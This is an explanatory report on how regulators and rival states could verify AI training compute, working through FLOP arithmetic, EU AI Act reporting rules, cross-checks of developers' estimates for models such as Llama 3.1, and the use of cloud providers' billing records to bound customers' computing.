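# Verifying training compute and other strategic AI quantities with aggregate and approximate measures

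## What is measured, and what verifying it requires

Verifying AI compute means checking, from outside, what an AI developer or a government claims about how much computing power it used to train a model, how many specialised chips it holds, or how it splits its computing power between research and paying customers. A regulator may need such checks to enforce a law. Rival states may need them more, since each will hesitate to limit its own AI work if it cannot tell whether the other has done the same. The party that checks a claim is the verifier, and the developer, data centre operator or state that made the claim is the inspected party. Verification is difficult because the best evidence (the model, its training data and the code) is also what the inspected party least wants to show.

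The hardware consists mainly of AI chips, processors that do very many multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American firm NVIDIA, one of which, the H100, is the field's standard for comparison. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected by fast network links so that they can work on a single job. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. Training is the process that produces a model. The chips process a huge body of data, often for months, and keep adjusting the model's numerical parameters, called weights. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so knowing which chips someone owns is not enough to determine whether they used them for training or inference.

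### From chips to operations

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, points out that a compute threshold, the quantity above which a legal or treaty duty applies, can take either form. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used both. It required notifying the government of any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and reporting any cluster capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second.

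A simple product connects chips with totals:

$$\text{training compute (FLOP)} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed (FLOP/s)} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time (s)}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a workload uses. A workload is any program that runs on a cluster, such as a training run or a service that answers users. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers commonly reach around 50% in training, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

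Take 10,000 H100s with a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, at 40% utilisation. Together they do

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

and they reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, the total at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{18}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

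*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of 10.2 kW for the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server. The cluster's 1,250 servers, which hold 10,000 H100s, therefore need about 12.8 MW, plus power for networking, storage and cooling. Similar arithmetic links the two thresholds in the American order. A cluster with a capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, would take 29 days at 40% utilisation to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

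The formula's inputs are rarely known exactly. A verifier may be able to count chips and days quite accurately but still have to guess the utilisation, which only the developer knows. Suppose the verifier is sure that the 10,000 chips ran for 29 days but can only place their utilisation between 30% and 50%. The total then lies between $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the verifier cannot tell whether the run crossed the European threshold.

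A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so two honest people can differ by a factor of two if they assume different formats. Estimates can also differ because training programs often recompute an intermediate result, which is quicker than fetching it from memory. Baker and colleagues separate model FLOP, which count each distinct operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. The repeats also use electricity, so an estimate based on power use can disagree with one based on the model's design even when nobody has lied.

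Stocks of mixed chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research organisation Epoch AI bases this unit on each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. ("Dense" means that the rate excludes the speedup chips get from skipping zeros.) The unit measures only speed. Two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in memory and network links, which also affect how good they are for training.

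Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The cluster in the example is about 1/1,500 of that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for all this hardware at over 10 GW, or roughly 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent. That is about half of what the server figure above implies. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the two figures may also differ in how much of the surrounding equipment they include. Either way, converting megawatts into FLOP requires knowing which chips draw the power.

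### Why compute

Governments worry about what a model can do, but nobody can yet measure that reliably enough for a treaty, which is part of the reason for counting operations instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from a panel of independent scientists, notes that techniques for examining the inner workings of models are not good enough to prove a model's properties to another party. It recommends compute as one of the most promising things to verify instead, because compute is necessary for frontier AI and is also detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. The last four properties come from Sastry and colleagues.

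Compute is detectable because leading clusters are so large. Each has tens of thousands of chips, draws dozens of megawatts and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. An owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. They also acknowledge that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it.

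Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm. Excludability matters more for enforcement than for verification. It is also the contested property, because some states already restrict exports of key hardware, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges, and a state subject to those restrictions has reason to suspect any scheme that tracks chips.

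Compute can be quantified because chips have known speeds and people can count them, but the skill of a research team has no comparable unit.

A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The chips also end up in only a few places. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. An agreement between those two governments alone would therefore cover about nine-tenths of that performance, although customers elsewhere use many of these machines over the internet.

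Baker and colleagues compare inputs to AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. AI chips are both specialised and bulky, so a verifier can account for them without prying into much else. Other inputs do worse on at least one of these criteria. Electricity leaves a large footprint, but everybody uses it. Training data and algorithms fit on equipment a person can carry. Engineers can work on other things, and some data centres need hardly any water.

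Training compute is not a measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues call it only a high-level proxy for capability, and they expect thresholds to need revision as better algorithms get more out of each operation. More seriously, training may become harder to detect, because developers have begun to train models across scattered sites over ordinary internet connections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 verification and enforcement mechanisms, reports that such efforts have produced models of up to 10 billion parameters and thinks that, if the trend continues, frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade. This is possible, but the evidence is still thin, because 10 billion parameters is far below the frontier and it is unclear from Ansari's source whether the technique can keep up.

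Other quantities besides training compute are also worth checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists computing capacity (the number of chips, their energy consumption and their speed), the location of AI systems, the data used in training, adherence to declared protocols such as safety tests, use in a particular sector such as health care or the military, and the division of compute between training and inference. Epoch AI already estimates something close to this division from public evidence. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes figures for the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference, as distinct from the compute they own. A strategic quantity is any number that indicates an actor's AI strength or direction. Examples include chip stock, data centre power and the share of compute that goes to research, and a state may care about them even where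 no law mentions them.

### Four questions a verifier has to answer

Knowing a number is not yet knowing that somebody kept a promise. Baker and colleagues start from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete, and arrive at four things that a verifier must establish:

1. Are the declared workloads what the inspected party says they are? A developer might declare one training run and carry out another.
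2. Do those workloads have the properties that the rules require? An honest declaration can still describe a forbidden model, or one that skipped a compulsory safety test.
3. Do the declared workloads account for all the computing at known sites? A declared data centre might run something extra on the side.
4. Are there hidden sites, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared?

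If the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no, it follows that no large-scale use of compute broke the rules. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. The limit is partly practical, because a regime that tried to police tens of AI chips would also have to police gamers. By Baker and colleagues' count, 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s.

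A verification scheme is about as good as its weakest check. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden site only 20% of the time, a rational cheat would build the hidden site, and the scheme would have roughly a 20% chance of catching it. This estimate ignores the possibility of cheating a little in several ways at once. The paper suggests stricter thresholds on each check to address this. Some rules require far fewer checks. To verify a cap on the computing power that a state or company owns, a verifier only needs to collect declarations and make sure that no large cluster is missing from them, because the cap doesn't depend on what the chips are used for.

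### Aggregate and detailed checks

An aggregate check, or coarse check, uses a total or an externally visible sign, without access to models, data or code. An electricity meter at a data centre's grid connection is one example. A steady draw of 13 MW for a month is consistent with a busy cluster of 10,000 H100s, and 1 MW would be too low. But the reading would be much the same if the cluster had spent the month on climate simulation, a limitation Ansari notes of power monitoring in general.

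A detailed check uses information from inside the computation. In re-execution, for example, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data used in between. The verifier picks a random stretch of training, loads the weights from its start, runs the same data through the same code and checks whether the result matches the weights saved at its end. This is still a detailed check even if it happens inside a sealed machine that outputs only "pass" or "fail", because the weights and code had to go in. More assurance generally requires more exposure, and much engineering work aims to reduce that trade-off. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 digest of a longer paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, includes both kinds of check. To verify that a data centre is not doing large-scale training,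 it suggests activity logs and re-running part of the work on trusted hardware, but also sorting workloads by power draw and network traffic.

Aggregate checks are most useful for detecting hidden sites. Chip counts, supply records, satellite images and electricity data can all provide evidence of whether a large cluster is undeclared, without anyone inspecting code. These sources vary in strength. Baker and colleagues treat tracking chips from the factory onwards as a main line of defence and satellite images only as a supplement, because an owner can disguise a building.

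An aggregate check can only partly establish whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at a known site. It can estimate how much computing the site did, or could have done, and sometimes that is enough. A hundred H100s running at peak speed for a year do about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, so a verifier who has counted a hundred chips can rule out that the site did a $10^{25}$ FLOP run by itself in that year. For 10,000 chips the total is $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so capacity alone can't rule out such a run. The verifier must then do compute accounting, which means adding up the declared workloads and comparing the sum with the site's total. This comparison is useful only if the declared workloads really took place, because an invented workload of the right size would also make the totals match. Baker and colleagues' methods therefore assume that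 the declared operations have already been verified, which requires a detailed check.

The remaining questions are whether declarations are accurate and what properties models have. An aggregate check can expose an impossible claim, such as a run too large for the chips that supposedly did it, but it cannot confirm that a possible claim is true. It also provides almost no evidence about whether a model passed a safety test. Using power draw to distinguish training from inference helps with some narrow rules, but Baker and colleagues judge it too coarse to fully answer any of the four questions.

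### How ready a method is

Proposals for verification range from meters that are already installed to chips that nobody has designed. Ansari sorts them into four steps adapted from technology readiness levels, a common engineering scale that runs from 1 (a bare idea) to 9 (a system in routine use).

| Maturity | Readiness level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Metering a site's power to detect large-scale computing |
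| Near term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Locating chips by the delay in their replies to known servers |
| Needs research and development | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters of operations inside the chip |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to construction | Training runs that start only once several parties have signed cryptographically |

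Ansari based the ratings on published literature, taking the more cautious verdict where sources disagreed, and did not test the mechanisms. The ratings measure readiness rather than accuracy. Power metering has the highest rating for coarse detection, yet Ansari found no published study of how often it would mistake other work for AI training. He rates software that recognises training from a cluster's power use and network traffic as deployable now if the operator cooperates, but only near term if the operator tries to fool it. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as on-chip counters and cryptographic proof of how a model was produced, mostly still need research and development.

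## A developer's reported training total, checked by calculation

The easiest aggregate check doesn't require visiting a data centre. A developer reports how many operations it used to train a model, and the verifier recalculates the total from other information the developer has disclosed, such as the size of the model or the hours its chips ran. The European Union's AI Act requires such reports, so it is the best example to work through.

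### What the AI Act asks for

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 52, the provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before the main run begins, because developers allocate chips to a large run well in advance. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, because its own later work on the same model also counts toward the total.

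The notification only has to give the total to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Most of the evidence a verifier would want is in the technical documentation that Article 53 and Annex XI require, which covers computing resources, training time, the model's design and its "known or estimated" energy consumption. The provider keeps this file and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

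According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models may not need to keep the file unless the model has systemic risk. An open-source developer that puts its training total just under the threshold may therefore have no duty to keep the documents that would show a verifier whether the total is right.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order measures up to and including a recall. It can designate a model as having systemic risk even if the provider fails to notify it. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

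So far these powers seem to have produced no public check of any provider's total, even since the Commission became able to issue fines. In April 2026, before that change, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures from developers, and that none of them had an independent technical means of confirming those figures.

Two American state laws also leave the counting to the developer and set up no technical check of the result. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

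### What belongs in the total

Training totals are comparable only if they include the same things. The European Commission starts from the broad rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and fine-tuning, the shorter stages that follow. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which are training examples written by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded examples count too, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total.

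The exclusions are fairly generous. Providers can leave out safety tests, other evaluations, and failed experiments that yielded only knowledge. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers to help train it. In distillation, where a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, they can leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Recomputed intermediate results don't count either, so the EU total counts model FLOP rather than hardware FLOP. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

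The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. They allow any method of estimation as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP may therefore have used as much as

$$1.3 \times 8 \times 10^{24} = 1.04 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is over the threshold. Any report between about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ leaves the legal question open even if everyone is honest. In practice this probably matters little, since few models will land in so narrow a band by accident, but it is the band where a provider has most reason to shade its assumptions.

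### Two formulas and one model

The standard treatment of how to check these figures is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It describes two estimates that use almost entirely different inputs.

As before, the hardware estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. Developers often report chips and time as a single number, chip-hours, which the verifier multiplies by 3,600 to get chip-seconds.

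The other estimate comes from the model itself. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a forward pass to produce a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. It then makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

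$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

This applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many other models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so for them $P$ should include only the active parameters. A verifier who used the total parameter count would overestimate the training compute, possibly by a lot.

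Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs to both formulas. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million H100-hours at 38–43% utilisation, according to its report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and the model card. An H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision is $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s.

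| Estimate | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | $6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13})$ | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| From the hardware, at 40% utilisation | $(3.084 \times 10^{7}) \times 3600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40$ | $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ |

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher. Across Meta's whole range of utilisation, the estimate ranges from 4.2 to $4.7 \times 10^{25}$, so the assumed 40% utilisation doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because the model formula omits the work of comparing each token with the others in a passage, which grows with the length of the text. A more detailed count that includes this work gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$. Some chip-hours may also have gone to restarts and other work outside the main calculation. The model is about four times over the European threshold on either estimate,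 so the gap doesn't affect whether it exceeds the threshold.

Llama is an easier case than most. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest making providers report both estimates and taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which would put each estimate within about 20% of the final figure in a typical case. For Llama the mean is $4.1 \times 10^{25}$, very close to the detailed count. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead. With a gap this small it makes no practical difference.)

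Each method has its own weak input. For the hardware estimate it is utilisation, which the study puts at 20–60% for language models in general. One of the Commission's own worked examples shows how much this can matter. It concerns an unnamed language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. But if that total were right, the other formula would imply a training set of

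$$\frac{6.5 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens},$$

or about 110 trillion, three times as many as the largest training set among the guidelines' other examples. It seems much more likely that the chips ran well below 50%, or that they spent some of those hours on something else. The example was only meant to show how the formula works, but it would probably fail the 30% test.

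The model estimate depends on parameter counts and the size of the training data, which developers guard more closely than chip-hours. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer hardware figures as the main basis for regulation. Hardware figures also cover all the work the chips did, whichever training technique the developer used, but it is hard to tell from them how much of that work counts toward the training total.

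The Commission did not adopt the study's proposal to require both estimates. A provider can report an estimate from just one method, so a regulator who wants the second has to request the inputs and calculate it. This is less convenient, but the regulator has the legal power to do it. The study rates the whole approach highly feasible, and on the maturity scale it is deployable now.

### Energy as a third estimate

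Annex XI also asks for energy consumption, which allows another check. The verifier divides the energy by the power each chip needs to get chip-hours, then puts those into the hardware formula. At 10.2 kW for an eight-chip H100 server, or 1.275 kW per chip, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours would take about 39 GWh. A declared consumption near that number would fit the declared hours.

The two sides have to agree on whether "energy" covers only the chips, whole servers or the entire building with its cooling. An H100's rated maximum is 700 watts, so the chips alone would account for only 22 GWh. If a provider declared that figure and the verifier took it for the energy of whole servers, the estimate would drop to 17 million chip-hours and $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a little over half the hardware estimate.

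The energy check can also be circular, because the law accepts estimates of energy consumption. In its model card, Meta calculates Llama's environmental impact from GPU-hours and the chip's rated power. A verifier who converted such a figure back into chip-hours would only recover the number Meta started with. The check is independent only if the energy figure comes from a meter, and even then it replaces just one input, the chip-hours.

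### What agreement between the estimates proves

Earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues found that estimates by the two methods usually agree to within a factor of 2, even when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs. The spread Erben and colleagues found across the 23 models is wide enough that some pairs of honest estimates probably differ by more than that. They treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. If the difference is between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10, it makes sense to ask for the inputs and the reasoning behind them.

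A factor of 10 is a loose test for a law with a sharp threshold. Runs of $4 \times 10^{25}$ and $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP differ by less than 5 times, yet only the provider of the larger run has to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The test would expose a wildly inconsistent report, such as one that used the wrong units or left out a whole stage of training. It would be much less useful for catching a provider that reported a total below the threshold when its run was a few times above it.

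More seriously, none of these comparisons can detect a consistent lie, because all the inputs come from the provider and all the formulas are simple products. Suppose a provider reported one-fifth of the true tokens, chip-hours and energy for a run like Llama's. The model estimate would fall to $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the hardware estimate to $8.8 \times 10^{24}$. Both would be below the threshold, the gap between them would still be 16%, and the energy figure would still agree with the chip-hours. The study acknowledges that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

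The check still has some use, because a provider that falsifies one number has to falsify every related number consistently, keep doing so as the regulator asks for more detail, and risk a fine if the numbers turn out not to match. But if the provider is determined to lie, the verifier needs at least one number from another source, such as a cloud company's records or a power meter at the site. An employee could also supply one, which is why the study also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers. The check doesn't help with models that nobody declared.

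### Models whose makers disclose little

Outsiders use the same formulas on models that have never been the subject of a public report, but they have to guess more of the inputs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Erben and colleagues cite a report that it trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, an older NVIDIA model with a peak speed of roughly $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Suppose that this is all anyone knows. The study gives two to four months as the usual length of a frontier run and, as above, 20–60% as the usual range of utilisation. The low end of both ranges gives

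$$25{,}000 \times (3 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.2 \times (5.2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s}) \approx 8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

and the high end gives about $4.7 \times 10^{25}$. The range spans a factor of 6, and the European threshold is inside it.

Epoch AI, which keeps the best-known public database of such figures, can often do better than this by combining clues, but the quality of an estimate depends on what the developer has disclosed. In a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes its training compute figures for OpenAI's o3 model as speculative. For o1, an earlier model, it says it isn't certain which base model OpenAI started from. Its best guess is that the additional training took less than 10% of the base model's training compute.

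The closed frontier models of 2026 also generally have no usable estimate, because their makers don't publish the parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours that the two formulas need. Post-training has also become a larger and less predictable part of the total. In 2025, when Erben and colleagues were writing, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about how it trained them and how it used the compute.

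Even a good outside estimate may not match the legal quantity. Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data generation, which the EU rules include if the data are not public. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about 25% of the pre-training budget. Leaving that out would use up almost all of the Commission's error margin, even if the estimate were otherwise exact.

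An alternative is to estimate training compute from a model's performance. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and better prediction goes with higher benchmark scores, so a score gives some indication of the compute used. Erben and colleagues suggest using this to identify models that perform suspiciously well for their reported total. The method's advantage is that it requires nothing from the developer. But a model can also perform well because its developer found a better way to train it, and recent progress has made this more common.

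### When the right total misleads

A total can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's essay argues that this is increasingly the case, first because some operations add far more capability than others. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when this stage began and 71% after 8,000 steps, although the stage used only a fifth as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base model.

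The second reason is that the total leaves out much of the relevant compute. A distilled model inherits ability from a larger one, whose training the EU rules don't count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. The total also leaves out compute for reward models. Finally, a model becomes more capable when users give it web search, a coding environment or more time to think, none of which is counted in training compute.

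Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This would exclude compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data, because another developer could reuse the data. The Commission does count compute for private synthetic data, because a recital of the Act mentions synthetic data by name. Erben and colleagues would also exclude compute for techniques that users apply to the finished model, but would count it if the developer used the same techniques during training.

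The rule handles reinforcement learning sensibly in principle, but it makes the calculation harder. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP and learning from it took $10^{11}$, so more than 99% of the compute went into generating the games. A verifier who applied $6PD$ to the learning alone would miss nearly all of that compute. The hardware estimate would be over 500 times higher, and an honest developer would fail the factor-of-10 test. To avoid this, the verifier needs a separate formula for each stage, with evidence of how much the model generated as well as how much it learned from. Language models are a less extreme case, but a simple comparison of two estimates proves less as generation takes up more of their training compute.

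Under the study's proposal, providers could also skip detailed accounting for techniques that together take less than 20% of training compute. This reduces paperwork, and 20% is about the size of the measurement error. But it could also exempt the reasoning stage of a model like o1, if Epoch AI's guess of under 10% is right. The proposal would allow the regulator to ask about a small but important stage, but that only helps if the regulator already suspects that the stage matters.

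The two sides disagree less about how to use a threshold than it first appears. Epoch AI thinks compute can still help identify which models deserve scrutiny, even if it can't precisely predict what they will do. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year, and they rely on the Commission's separate power to designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The two sides disagree mainly about how long a threshold will keep picking out the right models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if developers kept improving old base models with post-training that uses little compute, though they saw no sign of this when they wrote. Epoch AI's evidence on reasoning models suggests that they may have underestimated this risk. But Epoch AI also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing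 tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training came to use most of the compute budget, it would at least be too large to go missing from an honestly reported total.

For now, the main problem the study identifies is that a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP covers too many models. Its forecasts of how many would have passed that level by August 2026 ran into the hundreds, with very wide uncertainty, and no regulator could examine so many properly. The study recommends raising the threshold to $10^{26}$, which would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, at about $4 \times 10^{25}$. That is more or less the intention, since, according to the study, the current threshold includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

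## Cloud providers' records of their customers' computing

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have to track the chips' use to bill for it. These records give a verifier a figure that did not come from the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators could use this. It proposes that cloud providers do for AI rules roughly what banks do for rules against money laundering: know who their customers are, keep records, and flag activity that doesn't fit what the customer has declared.

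### What a cloud provider records

To bill a customer, a cloud provider needs to know which chips the customer had, how many, and for how long. Providers record short rentals to the hour or second, and longer reservations by the day or month. They also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. For maintenance, they track power draw and the traffic between servers, and some track how busy each chip is. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often use such data to understand what customers run and to tune their services. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code, training data or settings.

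Some of these records are much harder to distort than others. A customer can give a false name or address but can't easily change the number of chips or hours on the bill, because the provider allots the chips. Power and traffic records fall in between, since a customer can alter them by running its program differently, though this usually slows the program. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets whole servers and runs all the software on them, so the provider may have no readings from inside the chips, but the provider still controls the network.

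### From a bill to a ceiling

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers for 60 days. The bill comes to

$$8{,}000 \times 60 \times 24 = 1.152 \times 10^{7}\ \text{chip-hours}.$$

At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, those hours could yield at most

$$(1.152 \times 10^{7}) \times 3600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \approx 4.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

With 8-bit arithmetic the ceiling doubles to $8.2 \times 10^{25}$. No training on this rental can have used more than that, whatever the customer reports. The provider can therefore be sure that the rental alone did not produce a model above the $10^{26}$ threshold in California's and New York's laws. It can't rule out a model above the European threshold of $10^{25}$, because in 16-bit arithmetic the chips would reach that total at an average utilisation of only 24%, and Meta got about 40% when it trained Llama 3.1.

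Heim and colleagues call this kind of figure a theoretical compute budget, though they include an assumed utilisation. Leaving out utilisation gives a worse estimate but a firmer upper bound, which is more useful for deciding which customers to ignore. Reaching $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 14 million H100-hours at the 8-bit peak, or roughly 6,500 chips for 90 days, and very few customers rent that much. Heim and colleagues suggest that a realistic run of that size would use around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This is on the high side, since at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per chip and the same utilisation, 60,000 H100s would do about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in that time, and 38,000 would be enough to reach $10^{26}$.

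A provider can use other records to lower its upper estimate of a customer's computing. Its network map shows which servers could exchange data quickly, and two groups of servers without a fast link between them probably did not work on the same large training run. If the provider can read the chips' counters, it can use the number of instructions they executed instead of assuming they ran at peak speed. Power readings are a rougher substitute for the counters, because a chip's power draw does not rise in proportion to the work it does.

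Even a perfect measurement of the customer's total compute would give only an upper bound on its largest training run, because the same $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could have gone into one big model, twenty small ones, or a chatbot service with no training. But the calculation needs no new equipment and no access to anything confidential, so it is deployable now on the maturity scale.

### Telling training from other work

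To find out which of these the customer did, the provider has to sort its jobs by type, a task called workload classification. Heim and colleagues list several signals that should distinguish a large training run from other jobs.

| Signal | Large training run | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on one fast network | Tens of thousands (in 2024) | Small experiments, most fine-tuning |
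| How busy the chips are | Fairly constant | Inference, which follows demand |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular patterns | Many unrelated small jobs |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | Inference for outside users |
| Number format | Often low precision | Most scientific computing |

The customer would also declare what it intends to run. Software would check the declaration against these signals, and a person would follow up on doubtful cases.

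The best-known evidence that such software works is an accuracy of about 95% on a rather different task, identifying which neural network was running on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released readings from 3,430 jobs that researchers had run and labelled themselves. The jobs used ten families of neural network, divided into 26 variants, on NVIDIA's older V100 chips. The readings covered seven quantities, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Tang and colleagues' best method identified the network correctly 93% of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached just over 95% by summarising each job's whole history instead of a one-minute sample.

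All of those jobs were training jobs, so the test didn't measure whether software can tell training from inference. Nobody was trying to disguise the jobs, either. The 95% figure may also somewhat overstate the software's accuracy. Many jobs used several chips, each with its own record, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have split the data by record rather than by job. If so, the software was often tested on one chip's record after learning from another chip's record of the same job. Heim and colleagues add that researchers' own jobs are more uniform than real customers' jobs, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

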